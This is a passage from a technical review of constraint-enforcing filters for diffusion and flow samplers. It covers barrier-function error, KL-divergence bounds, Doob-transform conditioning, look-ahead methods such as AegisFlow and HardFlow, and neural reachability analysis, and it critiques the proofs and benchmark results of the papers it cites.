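Without noise, Δx is proportional to Δt, so the error per step is proportional to Δt². A run of duration T has T/Δt steps, so the total error is proportional to Δt, and taking more steps makes it as small as desired. With noise, Δx is proportional to √Δt, so the error per step is proportional to Δt. Gadginmath and colleagues point out that this error also shrinks with the step length. But the number of steps grows at the same rate, so the total error need not shrink.

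The barrier condition does correct some of the accumulated error, because it requires each step to remove a fraction αΔt of any existing violation. If each step misses this requirement by at most r, the final violation can't exceed r/(αΔt). When r is proportional to Δt and α is fixed, this bound doesn't depend on the number of sampling steps. At αΔt = 1, only the last step's error remains.

The direction of the error depends on the shape of h. For a round obstacle, h is the squared distance from the centre minus r², which curves upward. The true value is therefore never below the linear prediction, so a step that passes the approximate test also passes the exact one. The same is true of both obstacles in SafeDiffuser's maze. For a pixel that must match a reference colour, h is the tolerance minus a squared distance, which curves downward. The true value is then always lower than predicted,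 so every error is on the unsafe side.

In the window experiment, the tolerance was 0.005, but the largest error at any step ranged from 5.81 to 22.69, depending on the schedule. If these figures refer to single pixels, each is the squared distance that a pixel's colour moved in one step. The distances themselves would then range from 2.4 to 4.8, although black and white are only 3.5 apart. Errors this large probably occur early, when the noise is strong and later steps can still undo them.

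Gadginmath and colleagues found no violations in their finished samples, but they state that they prove no bound on the violation that accumulates over a run, because it depends on the network. The limit r/(αΔt) doesn't help much here, since it comes to about 900 with the smallest reported error and their setting of α = 0.5, even when adjusted for a run of only 200 steps.

The approximation is also unnecessary for these pixel constraints, because the exact condition requires the colour to lie in a ball around the reference colour, and a simple formula gives the nearest point in a ball. For other constraints, the software can compute h exactly for the finished output, even if earlier steps were approximate, and discard or repair any sample that fails.

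The difference between theorem and algorithm also matters for models that work on compressed codes. For these models, the filter uses the barrier h(D(z)), where the decoder D turns the code z into a picture. If h(D(z)) ≥ 0, the finished picture D(z) satisfies the constraint whether or not D is invertible. Gadginmath and colleagues found that the filter produced only a blurred window, which they attribute to the decoder not being invertible. More likely, either the linear approximation failed because the decoder is strongly curved, or no code decodes to that exact window.

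### When the filter has no correction to apply

The filter raises h by moving along its gradient, so it can do nothing where the gradient is zero. Gadginmath and colleagues conclude that a correction always exists, but they assume a nonzero gradient only on the edge of the allowed set, where h is zero. The edge of the tube starts at a much lower level of h and rises to zero. The filter may have to act at any level in that range, so the gradient must be nonzero throughout it.

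Even a round obstacle violates this requirement, because the gradient of h is zero at the centre. Random noise almost never puts a waypoint exactly there, but a waypoint nearby is also a problem. Suppose the obstacle has radius 1 and a waypoint is 0.01 from the centre, where the gradient has length 0.02. To raise h by 0.1, the linear formula moves the waypoint by 0.1/0.02 = 5, which puts it far outside the obstacle. That position is safe, but a move of 0.31 would have raised h by the required amount.

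Allowed sets with two separate parts have the same difficulty. In the test where a patch could match either of two windows, the gradient is zero at the average of the two pictures, because the pull toward one window cancels the pull toward the other. Any smooth barrier h that falls without limit far from both parts must have a point between them where the gradient is zero, like the top of a pass between two hills, so switching to another such barrier would not help. So although the induction covers sets of any shape, the linear filter isn't guaranteed to find a correction for all of them.

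In their work on tubes for machines, Gadginmath and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the controller can raise h from every point outside the allowed set, which rules out points with zero gradient there. The sampling paper requires a suitable correction only inside the set.

The filter can also have no solution when several constraints conflict, even if each gradient is nonzero. Suppose two round obstacles of radius 1 have centres one unit apart, and a waypoint lies halfway between the centres. One gradient points left and the other right, so no direction raises both values of h in the linear approximation. Moving the waypoint 0.87 perpendicular to the line between the centres would take it to the edge of both obstacles, but the QP can't find this move.

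The relaxation schedule can also conflict with α. At the published α of 0.5, h̃ may fall so slowly that h would have to end above its maximum in some of the experiments, and then no series of corrections can satisfy the theorem's premise. Setting αΔt = 1 removes the conflict, because the condition then requires only that the next point lie in the tube.

### The least that any constraint can cost

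A filter could satisfy a safety theorem by returning the same safe picture every time, so researchers also want to bound how far a filter shifts the output distribution. No method whose outputs all lie in the allowed set can reduce the KL divergence between the original and filtered distributions below a certain minimum.

Let p be the unmodified model's distribution, ρ the share of its outputs that are allowed, and q any distribution confined to the allowed set. Rejection sampling gives the distribution p_C, which equals p/ρ inside the set and zero outside. The KL divergence of q from p is the average of ln(q/p) over samples from q. All these samples lie in the allowed set, where p = ρ·p_C, so:

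ln(q/p) = ln(q/p_C) + ln(1/ρ)

Taking the average of both sides gives:

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_C) + ln(1/ρ)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the total is at least ln(1/ρ). Rejection sampling reaches this minimum, and every other distribution on the allowed set has a larger divergence. The minimum is 0.69 when half the model's outputs are allowed, 4.6 when 1% are, and 9.2 when one in 10,000 is. If the constraint is an exact equation that the model satisfies with probability zero, then ρ is zero and the divergence is infinite.

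### Testing the bound for the tube filter

Gadginmath and colleagues give an upper bound on the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original one:

KL ≤ ½ · average of Σ ‖uₖ‖²·Δt/gₖ²

The sum runs over all steps. They conclude that the smallest correction at each step also keeps the bound as small as possible at that step.

A one-step example, which is not from their paper, shows that the bound can't be right for this filter. Let Δt = 1, g = 1, h(x) = x and αΔt = 1, and let the model's velocity carry the starting point to 0. The unfiltered output is then the noise ξ, a standard normal variable. The filter does nothing when ξ is positive and adds −ξ when ξ is negative, which moves the output to 0. The approximation causes no error because h is linear.

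The average of ξ² is 1, and half of it comes from negative values, so the average of u² is one half and the formula gives a bound of 0.25. But only half the model's outputs are allowed, so the divergence must be at least ln 2, or about 0.69. It is actually infinite, as it was for projection, because half of the filtered outputs are exactly 0.

The proof by Gadginmath and colleagues treats the noise incorrectly. It holds both the current point and ξₖ fixed, which makes the correction a fixed number, and then compares two Gaussian distributions that differ by this shift. But fixing both also fixes the next point, so there is no Gaussian to compare. If ξₖ varies, the correction varies with it, and the result is no longer a shifted Gaussian. In the example, it is the right half of a bell curve plus a spike at zero.

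Two other corrections show what the formula does and doesn't measure. The first flips the sign of negative outputs, so −0.7 becomes 0.7. The second adds 2 to every output, regardless of the noise.

| Correction | Value of the formula | True KL divergence | Outputs outside the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest correction, to the edge | 0.25 | Infinite | 0% |
| Reflection at the edge | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0% |
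| Fixed shift of 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.3% |

Reflection moves each negative output twice as far as the smallest correction does, so its penalty under the formula is four times as large. But reflection returns exactly the distribution that rejection sampling would, which has the smallest possible divergence, so the smallest correction does not give the closest distribution in this case.

The formula is exact for the fixed shift. More generally, the KL bound holds for any correction that depends on the current point and step but not on the current noise, because the next point is then a shifted Gaussian. Such a correction can't guarantee safety, however, since a shifted Gaussian gives some probability to every region. The safety theorem relies on a filter that uses the current noise to choose its correction, so the KL bound isn't valid for that filter. Gadginmath and colleagues apply both results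 to the same filter, but the safety theorem still holds because it doesn't depend on the bound.

Points also pile up when αΔt < 1, because the filter moves some of them exactly onto a level set of h̃ that depends on the previous point. Averaging over previous points can spread out these concentrations, so the final distribution may have a finite divergence. But the proof bounds the divergence between whole trajectories, which is infinite whenever the filter has a nonzero probability of acting.

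The advice to correct early may still be sound. For corrections that ignore the current noise, the formula correctly implies that a given push causes less distortion when the noise is strong. When the filter does use the current noise, noise from later steps can blur an early pile-up, but a pile-up created at the last step remains sharp. This is a reason to expect less distortion from early correction, but it doesn't show how much less.

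The bound does not cover deterministic samplers. The KL divergence between the finished outputs of two such samplers can still be finite, because two smooth flows that start from the same Gaussian noise both spread their outputs over the whole space. Gadginmath and colleagues argue that the divergence is no longer meaningful here, since two different deterministic flows generally end in distributions with no overlap, but that is true of whole trajectories, not of finished outputs. The minimum of ln(1/ρ) therefore applies to deterministic samplers too.

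## Can the sampler look ahead instead of correcting each step?

A minimum-norm filter finds the smallest correction for the current step without accounting for later steps, so its corrections over a full run can be larger than necessary. Suppose the allowed set is x ≥ 0, the model's velocity is −1, there is no noise, and sampling takes ten steps of 0.1. A point that starts at 0.5 would finish at −0.5. With αΔt = 1, the filter does nothing for five steps while the point falls to zero, then adds 1 to the velocity for the other five to hold it there. A constant correction of 0.5 from the start would also bring the point to zero at the end. The squared correction times its duration is 0.5 for the filter and 0.25 for the constant correction.

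In two dimensions, late correction can also change where the sample ends up. If a round obstacle lies between a sample and its target, the filter removes only the part of the motion that leads into the obstacle. The sample then slides along the edge, or stops if its velocity points straight at the centre. A small sideways push earlier would have carried it past. *AegisFlow* (Liu, Zhang and You, 2026) shows this with a flow model that places points along the outline of a cat. The experiment guided the points toward the cat's eyes, with a ball of yarn in the way. Guidance alone sent many points through the ball. A minimum-norm filter kept them all out but gave a much worse result.

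A smaller α makes the filter act earlier, but the filter still responds only to the current margin, even if the model is about to move the sample away from the edge by itself. To do better, the sampler needs an estimate of where the sample will end.

### Conditioning on success

The success probability π(x, k) is the chance that the unmodified model, now at x with k steps left, ends in the allowed set. At k = 0 it is 1 inside the set and 0 outside. At every earlier step, it equals the average of its values one step later:

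π(xₖ, k) = average of π(xₖ₋₁, k − 1) over the noise in the next step

This is the probability version of the safety Bellman equation. The value function V gives the margin under the best corrections, while π gives the chance of success without any. Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, use the continuous form, in which t runs from noise to output and ∇²π is the sum of the second derivatives of π:

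∂π/∂t + v·∇π + ½g²·∇²π = 0

Now imagine running the model many times and keeping only the successful runs. By Bayes' theorem, the next point in these runs has its usual probability multiplied by π(xₖ₋₁, k − 1)/π(xₖ, k). This reweighting is Doob's transform, named after the mathematician Joseph Doob. Over a short step, log π is nearly linear, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts its centre without changing its width. The reweighting therefore amounts to an extra push:

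xₖ₋₁ = xₖ + [v(xₖ, k) + gₖ²·∇log π(xₖ, k)]·Δt + gₖ·√Δt·ξₖ

Guo and colleagues prove that in continuous time the output follows the model's own distribution restricted to C. Among distributions confined to C, this one has the smallest possible KL divergence from the model's, ln(1/ρ). Rejection sampling gives the same distribution, but this method discards no runs. The starting noise needs reweighting too, as *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) also notes. A starting point with twice another's chance of success needs twice the weight.

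For a one-dimensional example, let the point start at 0 and move by noise alone, with g = 1 and a total duration of 1. The unmodified output is a standard normal variable, and half of the outputs satisfy x ≥ 0. With time τ left, π = Φ(x/√τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The push at three positions is:

| Time left | Push at x = −1 | Push at x = 0 | Push at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
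| 1 | 1.53 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 1.60 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 7.98 | 0.00 |

Early in sampling, even a point inside the set gets a push, because noise may still carry it out. Near the deadline, a point well inside gets almost no push, while a point outside at distance |x| from the edge gets a push of about |x|/τ, the speed needed to reach the edge in the remaining time τ. SafeFlow's gain of 1/(1 − t) requires the same speed.

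The outputs form the right half of the bell curve, and their KL divergence from the full curve is ln 2, or about 0.69. In the one-step version of this example, the smallest correction made the divergence infinite. Doob's push depends on the current point but not on the current noise, so the KL formula of Gadginmath and colleagues is valid here and also gives ln 2 in continuous time.

Like any correction chosen before the noise is known, the push cannot guarantee that the sample lands in the set after a finite number of steps, even when π is exact. A point at 0.05 with one step of 0.01 left still has a 16% chance of landing outside after the push. The fix is to reweight the step exactly instead of shifting it, using the discrete rule in *ENCORE* (2026). In the last step, this means redrawing the noise until the point lands in the set.

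The transform also needs noise. In a deterministic sampler, the current point already determines the output, so π is 1 or 0 and its gradient gives no direction. Guo and colleagues therefore take π from the stochastic sampler and add half the push to the deterministic one. If all quantities are exact and the starting noise is right, the two samplers have the same distribution at every moment.

### Learning the success probability

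*ENCORE* describes exact guidance of this kind as intractable, because each value of π is an average over all the ways the rest of the run could go. Guo and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate π. They run the unmodified model many times, label each output 1 if it is in C and 0 otherwise, and train the network to predict the label from the run's intermediate points. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is π.

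The sampler needs ∇log π, however, and an accurate estimate of π can have an inaccurate gradient. For example, adding 0.001·sin(1000x) changes π by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 1. Guo and colleagues therefore also train a second network to estimate the gradient directly. Over a short step, the random part of the change in π is ∇π times the random part of the change in x. Multiplying the two changes and dividing by g²Δt gives ∇π on average, so the network can use the result as its training target.

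Once the networks are trained, each sample takes a single run, whereas rejection needs about 1/ρ runs on average. But rare successes also make training harder. If ρ is 0.0001, 100,000 training runs contain only about ten successes. A new constraint also requires new training.

Guo and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the guided outputs and real data restricted to C. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Their two main lemmas combine to:

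distance ≤ (3/2ρ)·(distance of the unmodified model from the data) + ½·η·g_max·√T

η is the largest error in the learned ∇log π, g_max is the largest noise strength and T is the duration of sampling. The first term shows how rare constraints magnify the model's errors. At ρ = 0.01, a distance of 0.001 can become 0.15. The second term limits the share of forbidden outputs, since exact conditioning would produce none. With η = 0.1 and g_max = T = 1, it allows up to 5% of outputs to be forbidden.

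The second term is optimistic in two ways. The algorithms start from ordinary noise instead of reweighted noise, and the proof leaves out the resulting error. The bound also assumes that the error is at most η everywhere, although the true push outside the set grows without limit as the remaining time approaches zero. Guo and colleagues note that the proof requires accuracy along guided runs, whereas training uses unguided ones. They conjecture that a sufficiently flexible network would be accurate at every point.

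A second theorem gives a bound in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Rarity still affects this bound, although Guo and colleagues say it does not grow with 1/ρ. Its constant depends on an upper limit on the average of π^(−3/2) over successful runs, and that average is at least ρ^(−3/2), or 1,000 at ρ = 0.01. The theorem also requires distributions with a single peak, so it does not cover models that produce several distinct kinds of output.

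In the simplest experiment, the model's outputs had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and only values above 3 were allowed, about 16% of outputs. The largest gap between the generated and exact cumulative distributions was 0.069 when the sampler used the gradient of the learned π and 0.044 when it used the separately learned gradient. Both gaps are small, but the statistical tests rule out an exact match. In two dimensions, with both coordinates required to exceed 1, learning the gradient separately reduced the Wasserstein distance from 0.345 to 0.077.

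The method was less accurate on share prices. Guo and colleagues trained a model on 64-day histories of four US stocks and conditioned it on Tesla losing more than 5% over the last ten days. Among the unmodified model's outputs that met this condition, an equal-weight portfolio returned −2.2% on average over the last five days. At its theoretical strength of 1, the learned push was far too weak, and the average return was −0.01% with the first version and −0.36% with the second. Multiplying the push by 5 in the first version and by 2 in the second brought the averages to −1.3% and −1.1%. On later market data, both versions estimated the size of rare losses to within one percentage point but understated the average loss by about half. The study does not report what share of the generated histories met the Tesla condition.

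A test on waiting times did measure violations. Without conditioning, the times had a mean of 1, and 63% would be shorter than that. When the condition required them to exceed 1, about 9% of the generated times were still shorter. Guo and colleagues consider this loose enforcement more realistic than a strict cutoff. In their simulated hospital, with faster arrivals and longer stays than usual, loose enforcement made queues grow more slowly than the exact conditional distributions did. It may suit a stress test, but a 9% failure rate would be unacceptable for a safety constraint.

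*Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoids training by simulating the rest of the run many times from the current point. The share of successes estimates π, and the first random step of each successful simulation provides an estimate of its gradient. The method therefore works for constraints that have no gradient. If few simulations succeed, the push is divided by a number close to zero and becomes very large, so the method sets a minimum for the denominator. This keeps the push stable but makes it too weak where success is unlikely. With 50 simulations at each of 100 steps, the basic version takes about 250,000 network evaluations instead of 100, though the paper also presents a faster version.

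### A barrier cost along the whole path

Liu and colleagues look ahead by giving each complete run a cost and searching for the corrections that minimise it:

total cost = ∫ [(λ/2)·‖u‖² + β·B(x, t)] dt + Ψ(output)

The first term penalises large corrections. B penalises closeness to the edge of the allowed set and becomes infinite at the edge. The set changes during sampling, like the tube of Gadginmath and colleagues. Ψ scores the finished output, for example by how poorly a picture matches a text prompt. λ and β set the balance between the terms.

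Let J(x, t) be the lowest cost still to come from x at time t. It satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation, the continuous form of a Bellman rule:

−∂J/∂t = v·∇J + β·B − ‖∇J‖²/(2λ)

The best correction is u = −∇J/λ, which moves the sample toward lower future cost J. Doob's push has the same form, with J = −log π and λ = 1/g². If B rises steeply enough near the edge, any run that touches the edge has infinite cost, so the exact solution never touches it. Liu and colleagues prove this for sets that do not change too quickly.

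For a picture or a long plan, nobody can solve the HJB equation exactly. Liu and colleagues simplify it by treating some of its changing coefficients as constants, which gives:

u ≈ −s·β·∇B(x, t) − (1/λ)·∇Ψ(y)

Here y is the output that the flow would reach from x, and s is the time left divided by λ. The algorithm generates a complete run, then uses this formula to update the correction at every moment. It repeats this process 15 times in the maze.

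The formula computes the target term from the predicted output, but it computes the barrier term from the current point alone, as if the barrier cost would stay the same for the rest of the run. An obstacle that the sample will meet later therefore has no effect on the barrier term now. The factor s also shrinks to zero by the end of sampling, so the method avoids edges most strongly early on. Liu and colleagues state that the safety proof does not automatically cover the approximate correction or the algorithm's output, and suggest adding a minimum-norm filter as a safeguard.

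The first test was to edit photographs of faces to match prompts such as "old" or "angry" without changing the person's identity. It compared OC-Flow, an existing guidance method, with and without a minimum-norm filter. CLIP measures how well a picture matches the prompt, LPIPS measures how different it looks from the original, and the last column shows the similarity of the two faces according to a face-recognition network.

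| Method | CLIP (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC-Flow | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.732 |
| OC-Flow with filter, gentle edit | 0.299 | 0.152 | 0.937 |
| AegisFlow, gentle edit | 0.299 | 0.152 | 0.903 |
| OC-Flow with filter, strong edit | 0.309 | 0.242 | 0.901 |
| AegisFlow, strong edit | 0.309 | 0.188 | 0.901 |

The short-sighted filter was at least as good for gentle edits and preserved the face better, but for strong edits AegisFlow matched the prompt equally well with less visible change. These results are consistent with looking ahead helping mainly when guidance pushes hard against the constraint. AegisFlow was also faster here, taking 434 seconds per picture compared with 518 for OC-Flow with the filter.

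In the two-obstacle maze, AegisFlow and SafeFlowMatcher both cleared both obstacles in all 100 trials, so the main practical difference was time. AegisFlow took 44 seconds per plan and SafeFlowMatcher took 4. AegisFlow's worst margins were larger, at 0.049 and 0.071, compared with 0.020 and 0.041 for SafeFlowMatcher. Its paths also had 14% less curvature, but it minimised curvature and acceleration directly and SafeFlowMatcher did not. Their scores were almost equal, at 1.635 for AegisFlow and 1.632 for SafeFlowMatcher.

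In the last test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a line without hitting obstacles, some of which were not in the training data. AegisFlow reached the line safely in 98% of trials, compared with 22% for the unmodified flow model. DPCC, a projection-based planner, was also safe in 98% of trials, but took an average of 69 moves, compared with 63 for AegisFlow. AegisFlow's failures in the other 2% of trials are consistent with its lack of a guarantee.

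### Constraining only the endpoint

AegisFlow constrains every draft, although only the finished output matters. *HardFlow* (Li, Alim and Azizan, 2025) requires only the output to lie in C. Among the corrections that achieve this, it searches for those that minimise a task cost, such as the length of a robot's path, plus the total size of the corrections.

Solving this for a whole run at once is impractical. For a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels and 100 steps, the problem has about 39 million unknowns, and the constraint on the output acts on early corrections through 100 passes of the network. HardFlow instead solves a smaller problem at each step. With t the fraction of sampling completed, a step has four parts:

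1. The sampler takes an ordinary step to a point x̄.
2. The network predicts the finished output ȳ from x̄.
3. A solver finds the allowed output y that minimises (task cost of y) + (λt²/2Δt)·‖y − ȳ‖².
4. The sampler moves x̄ by t·(y − ȳ) and continues from there.

Without a task cost, part 3 projects the predicted output onto the constraints. The method then closely resembles that of Utkarsh and colleagues, except that it also handles inequalities. Because the constraints apply to the prediction, the solver's problem doesn't include the network, and a wall keeps its simple shape rather than the complicated one it would have in the space of noisy drafts.

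At the last step, t = 1 and ȳ = x̄, so the output is exactly y. Li and colleagues use this to prove that the output satisfies the constraint whenever the solver finds an allowed point at that step, however poor the earlier predictions were. The guarantee therefore depends only on the last step, and the earlier corrections serve to make the final one small.

Li and colleagues also bound how much more the one-step scheme can cost than solving the whole run at once:

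extra cost ≤ 2·Σ (L·εᵢ + Γᵢ·Δt)

L measures how sharply the task cost can change with the output, and εᵢ is the largest change in the predicted output over one uncorrected step. Γᵢ covers the effect of ignoring later corrections and the effort needed to keep the predicted output within the allowed set. The bound stays finite as the steps become shorter and more numerous, but it does not shrink to zero. The bound assumes that a solver finds the best solution to both problems, which is hard to ensure when obstacles make them non-convex. A separate theorem covers the shortcut in part 4, which is most accurate late in sampling. Neither result limits how far the output distribution moves from the model's, and samples can still pile up on the edge of the allowed set, as they do with projection.

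Li and colleagues tested HardFlow on the same robot-arm benchmark as Liu and colleagues. In 50 trials, a trial counted as safe if the simulated arm reached the target without a collision. These are the results:

| Method | Safe trials | Moves to target, safe trials | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified flow model | 6% | 58.7 | 0.060 |
| Guidance | 18% | 61.7 | 0.992 |
| Best allowed plan out of 64 | 50% | 63.2 | 0.059 |
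| Optimising only the finished plan | 4% | 57.5 | 0.054 |
| Projection at every step | 46% | 67.2 | 0.349 |
| Projection in the second half | 76% | 67 | 0.236 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0% | – | 6.70 |
| HardFlow | 100% | 52.5 | 0.190 |

Optimising only the finished plan produced plans that met the constraints, but the arm could not follow them reliably. Correcting during sampling avoided this if the corrections stayed small. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty on large corrections from HardFlow, its safety rate fell to 10%. HardFlow was safe in every trial when it corrected only the second half of the steps, but in 84% of trials when it corrected only the last fifth.

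Li and colleagues, who developed HardFlow, ran both methods to compare it with SafeFlowMatcher. In the maze, both were safe in all 50 trials. HardFlow scored 1.62 and took 4.1 seconds per plan, while SafeFlowMatcher scored 1.60 and took 7.6 seconds. On the robot arm, SafeFlowMatcher failed every trial, which Li and colleagues attribute to the many non-convex obstacles. But it did worse than the unmodified model, which suggests that poor settings or plans the arm could not follow also contributed. Li and colleagues say that SafeFlowMatcher's barrier settings need careful tuning, so the result is weak evidence about what it could do with better settings.

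HardFlow's advantage was smaller where projection already prevented violations. In a test of controlling Burgers' equation within limits, four projection methods also had no violations, but HardFlow used 22% less control energy than the best of them. In face editing with a fixed limit on visible change, HardFlow met the limit in every picture, while OC-Flow met it in 3%. Their CLIP scores were close, at 0.317 and 0.322, and HardFlow took a third of the time.

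No published test compares HardFlow with AegisFlow directly. Their robot-arm results are not comparable, because the unmodified model was safe in 22% of trials in one study and 6% in the other.

### What each method gives up

Exact conditioning gives safety and the closest possible match to the model, but it takes too much computation beyond a few variables. Learning π makes each sample quick to compute, but safety is no longer certain and the match to the model becomes approximate. AegisFlow also lacks certain safety, and it is slower in the maze. It penalises large corrections but does not bound how far the distribution shifts. HardFlow satisfies the constraint on the output exactly whenever its solver succeeds, but it does not guarantee fidelity to the model and has to solve an optimisation problem at many of the steps.

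As with ordinary guidance, rejecting failed outputs from the approximate methods ensures that every accepted output satisfies the constraint. At the 9% failure rate of the waiting-time test, this takes about 1.1 runs per accepted output, compared with 2.7 for rejection from the unmodified model.

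## What limits these filters in high dimension?

Reachability analysis computes the value function V over the whole state space, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. Barrier filters can also require a lot of computation, but they work only at the points the sampler visits, so the amount depends mainly on how many constraints there are and how they interact.

### Why grids stop at about six variables

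The standard solver for V divides the range of each variable into, say, 100 points and stores a value for every combination. Four variables need 10⁸ values, or 400 megabytes at four bytes each. Six variables need 10¹² values, or four terabytes, and the solver has to update all of them many times. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 variables, and the compressed code in Stable Diffusion has 16,384. Even with two points per variable, a grid for that code would need about 10⁴⁹³² values.

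Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) note in *ConDR* that exact methods can handle higher dimensions when a system splits into self-contained parts. An image model doesn't split this way, because its network computes each pixel's change from the whole draft image.

### Neural value functions

*DeepReach* (2020) replaced the grid with a neural network that takes a state and the time left, τ, and returns an estimate of V. The network learns from the continuous form of the safety Bellman equation:

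max{∂V/∂τ − H, V − h} = 0, with V = h at τ = 0

Here H is the fastest rate at which the best available input can raise V against the worst disturbance. Training requires no solved examples. The computer picks random states and times, calculates the left side of the equation, called the residual, and adjusts the network to bring it closer to zero. Borquez and colleagues trained such a network for a rocket with six state variables in about two hours on one graphics card. The network had three hidden layers of 512 neurons, so roughly half a million weights replaced 10¹² grid values.

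In practice the residual never reaches zero everywhere. Givens and colleagues explain that a positive residual pushes the learned value above the true one, so the network can classify an unsafe state as safe. DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, although a negative one only makes the network too cautious.

Their method, ConDR, penalises errors in the dangerous direction more heavily and trains towards a residual of −ε instead of zero. The exact solution of this shifted problem never exceeds the true V and lies at most ετ below it. ConDR also computes its estimate as h minus a positive correction, so it can't classify a state that violates the constraint as safe. Derajić uses the same construction for robot navigation. On four simulated systems with 3 to 13 variables, ConDR had fewer collisions than DeepReach and a more recent variant, and misclassified fewer unsafe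 states as safe.

The trained network still only approximates the shifted solution. If its residual for the original equation is at most δ everywhere, engineers can restore the guarantee by treating a state as safe only when the learned value exceeds δ times the time horizon. But they can measure the residual only at finitely many points, and Givens and colleagues acknowledge that these samples give only a probabilistic estimate of δ.

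### Learning from simulated runs

Researchers have also trained value functions by reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves through trial runs. This works even when the system's equations are unknown. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists results with up to 112 variables, most of them laser scanner readings.

The safety Bellman equation has false solutions when there is no time limit. Suppose h is never below −100. Then V = −100 everywhere satisfies V(x) = min{h(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u))}, even though it implies that failure is unavoidable from every state. A grid solver that starts from V = h avoids this solution, but a network trained on its own estimates may not.

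The usual remedy is a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ)·h(x) + γ·min{h(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u))}

Repeated updates converge to this equation's only solution, but that solution isn't the true V. For example, a state with a margin of 1 that must fail with a margin of −1 after 200 steps has a true value of −1. With γ = 0.99, its discounted value is 1 − 2·0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.73, so the filter would classify it as safe. A γ closer to 1 reduces the error but makes training less stable.

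*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) avoids the discount by solving for one moment at a time, backward from the end. Each value combines the known value at the next moment, with weight 1 − β, and the unknown value at a neighbouring state, with weight β. Because β is below 1, the updates converge, and the result approaches the true V as the steps in time and space shrink. But smaller steps in space push β toward 1, which magnifies the network's errors. According to the bound the paper uses, an error of δ in each update can worsen the resulting controller's performance by up to 4δ at β = 0.5 and 180δ at β = 0.9.

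In tests on systems with up to 40 variables, the method was about as accurate overall as DeepReach-type methods. But on the two systems where the edge of the safe set was examined, it located that edge more accurately and was less sensitive to the learning rate.

In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) also work backward in short time windows. To choose an input, they compare the learned values that follow from its highest and lowest settings, so training doesn't need the gradient of V. They tested the method on two cars passing each other in a narrow passage and on a quadrotor flying through a gate. The table gives the share of all states that each method classified as safe and the share that a sampling check confirmed.

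| Task | Method | Claimed safe | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow passage | DeepReach with simulated examples | 0.67% | 0% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 13.19% | 0% |
| | Feng and colleagues | 4.99% | 3.76% |
| Quadrotor | DeepReach with simulated examples | 2.06% | 0% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 67.67% | 0% |
| | Feng and colleagues | 3.73% | 3.65% |

The confirmed shares are small partly because failure is unavoidable from most random states, such as when a car is heading for an obstacle at high speed. The reinforcement learning result for the quadrotor is more worrying, because the method classified two thirds of all states as safe but its controller failed from every state tested.

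### Checking a learned value function

The sampling check draws random states whose learned value exceeds some threshold and simulates the controller from each. Feng and colleagues required a failure rate of at most 1%, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. If the true failure rate were above 1%, the chance of N successes in a row would be less than 0.99ᴺ, so about 2,300 runs without a failure are enough. This number is the same for 3 variables or 3,000, so sampling still works in dimensions too high for grids. Stricter standards take far more runs, about 23 million to show with the same confidence that fewer than one state in a million fails.

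The result applies to states drawn at random, but a filter acts mostly at the edge of the safe set, where a small error in V is enough to change whether a state counts as safe. The failure rate can therefore be low over the whole set but much higher at the edge. Lee and colleagues took measurements at the edge and found errors that the overall accuracy did not show.

A proof that the barrier condition holds has to cover every state. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into small regions and bounds the network, its gradient and the system's motion in each region by linear functions. If the bounds don't show that the condition holds throughout a region, the method splits that region further. It could verify larger networks than earlier methods that work with the exact formulas.

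The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Halving the range of every variable once gives 8,192 regions for 13 variables and about 10²⁴ for 80. Splitting only the difficult regions helps, but a high-dimensional system may have many of them. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, 2024) presents verified value functions for nine common control tasks.

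These are the largest systems in the studies above for each kind of evidence short of a full proof for a network:

| Evidence | System | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical solution on a grid | Various, in the survey by Ganai and colleagues | 6 |
| Failure rate from sampled runs | Quadrotor, Feng and colleagues | 13 |
| Comparison with a known exact solution | Simulated network, Feng and colleagues | 80 |
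| Performance in test runs only | Robot with a laser scanner, in the same survey | 112 |

The 80-variable network has a known solution because its equations split into simple parts. Even on this network, Feng and colleagues' method misclassified about 2% of the failing states as successful.

Learned filters can work well without a certificate. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) used one on a full-size car near the limit of its grip. The car stayed within its boundaries in every session, although they call the learned value function an "uncertified certificate".

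Feng and colleagues also trained a filter for a simulated racing car. The filter's input is a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, which has 16,384 values, as many as a Stable Diffusion code. In 50 trials on familiar and new tracks, the filtered car never crashed, whereas the unfiltered one crashed in about half. This doesn't mean that reachability works in 16,384 dimensions, because the picture is a map of the track around the car. It changes only when the car moves, and a few numbers describe that motion, whereas in a sampler every value can change separately.

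### Why a sampler can often do without reachability

A car needs reachability analysis because its driver controls only the steering, accelerator and brakes, each within limits. A sampler's filter, by contrast, can add any amount to every number in the draft. Xiao and colleagues use a correction with as many components as the plan, and Gadginmath and colleagues do the same for images.

With such a correction, the next point can be any point y, whatever the model proposed and whatever the noise was. The Bellman equation then becomes

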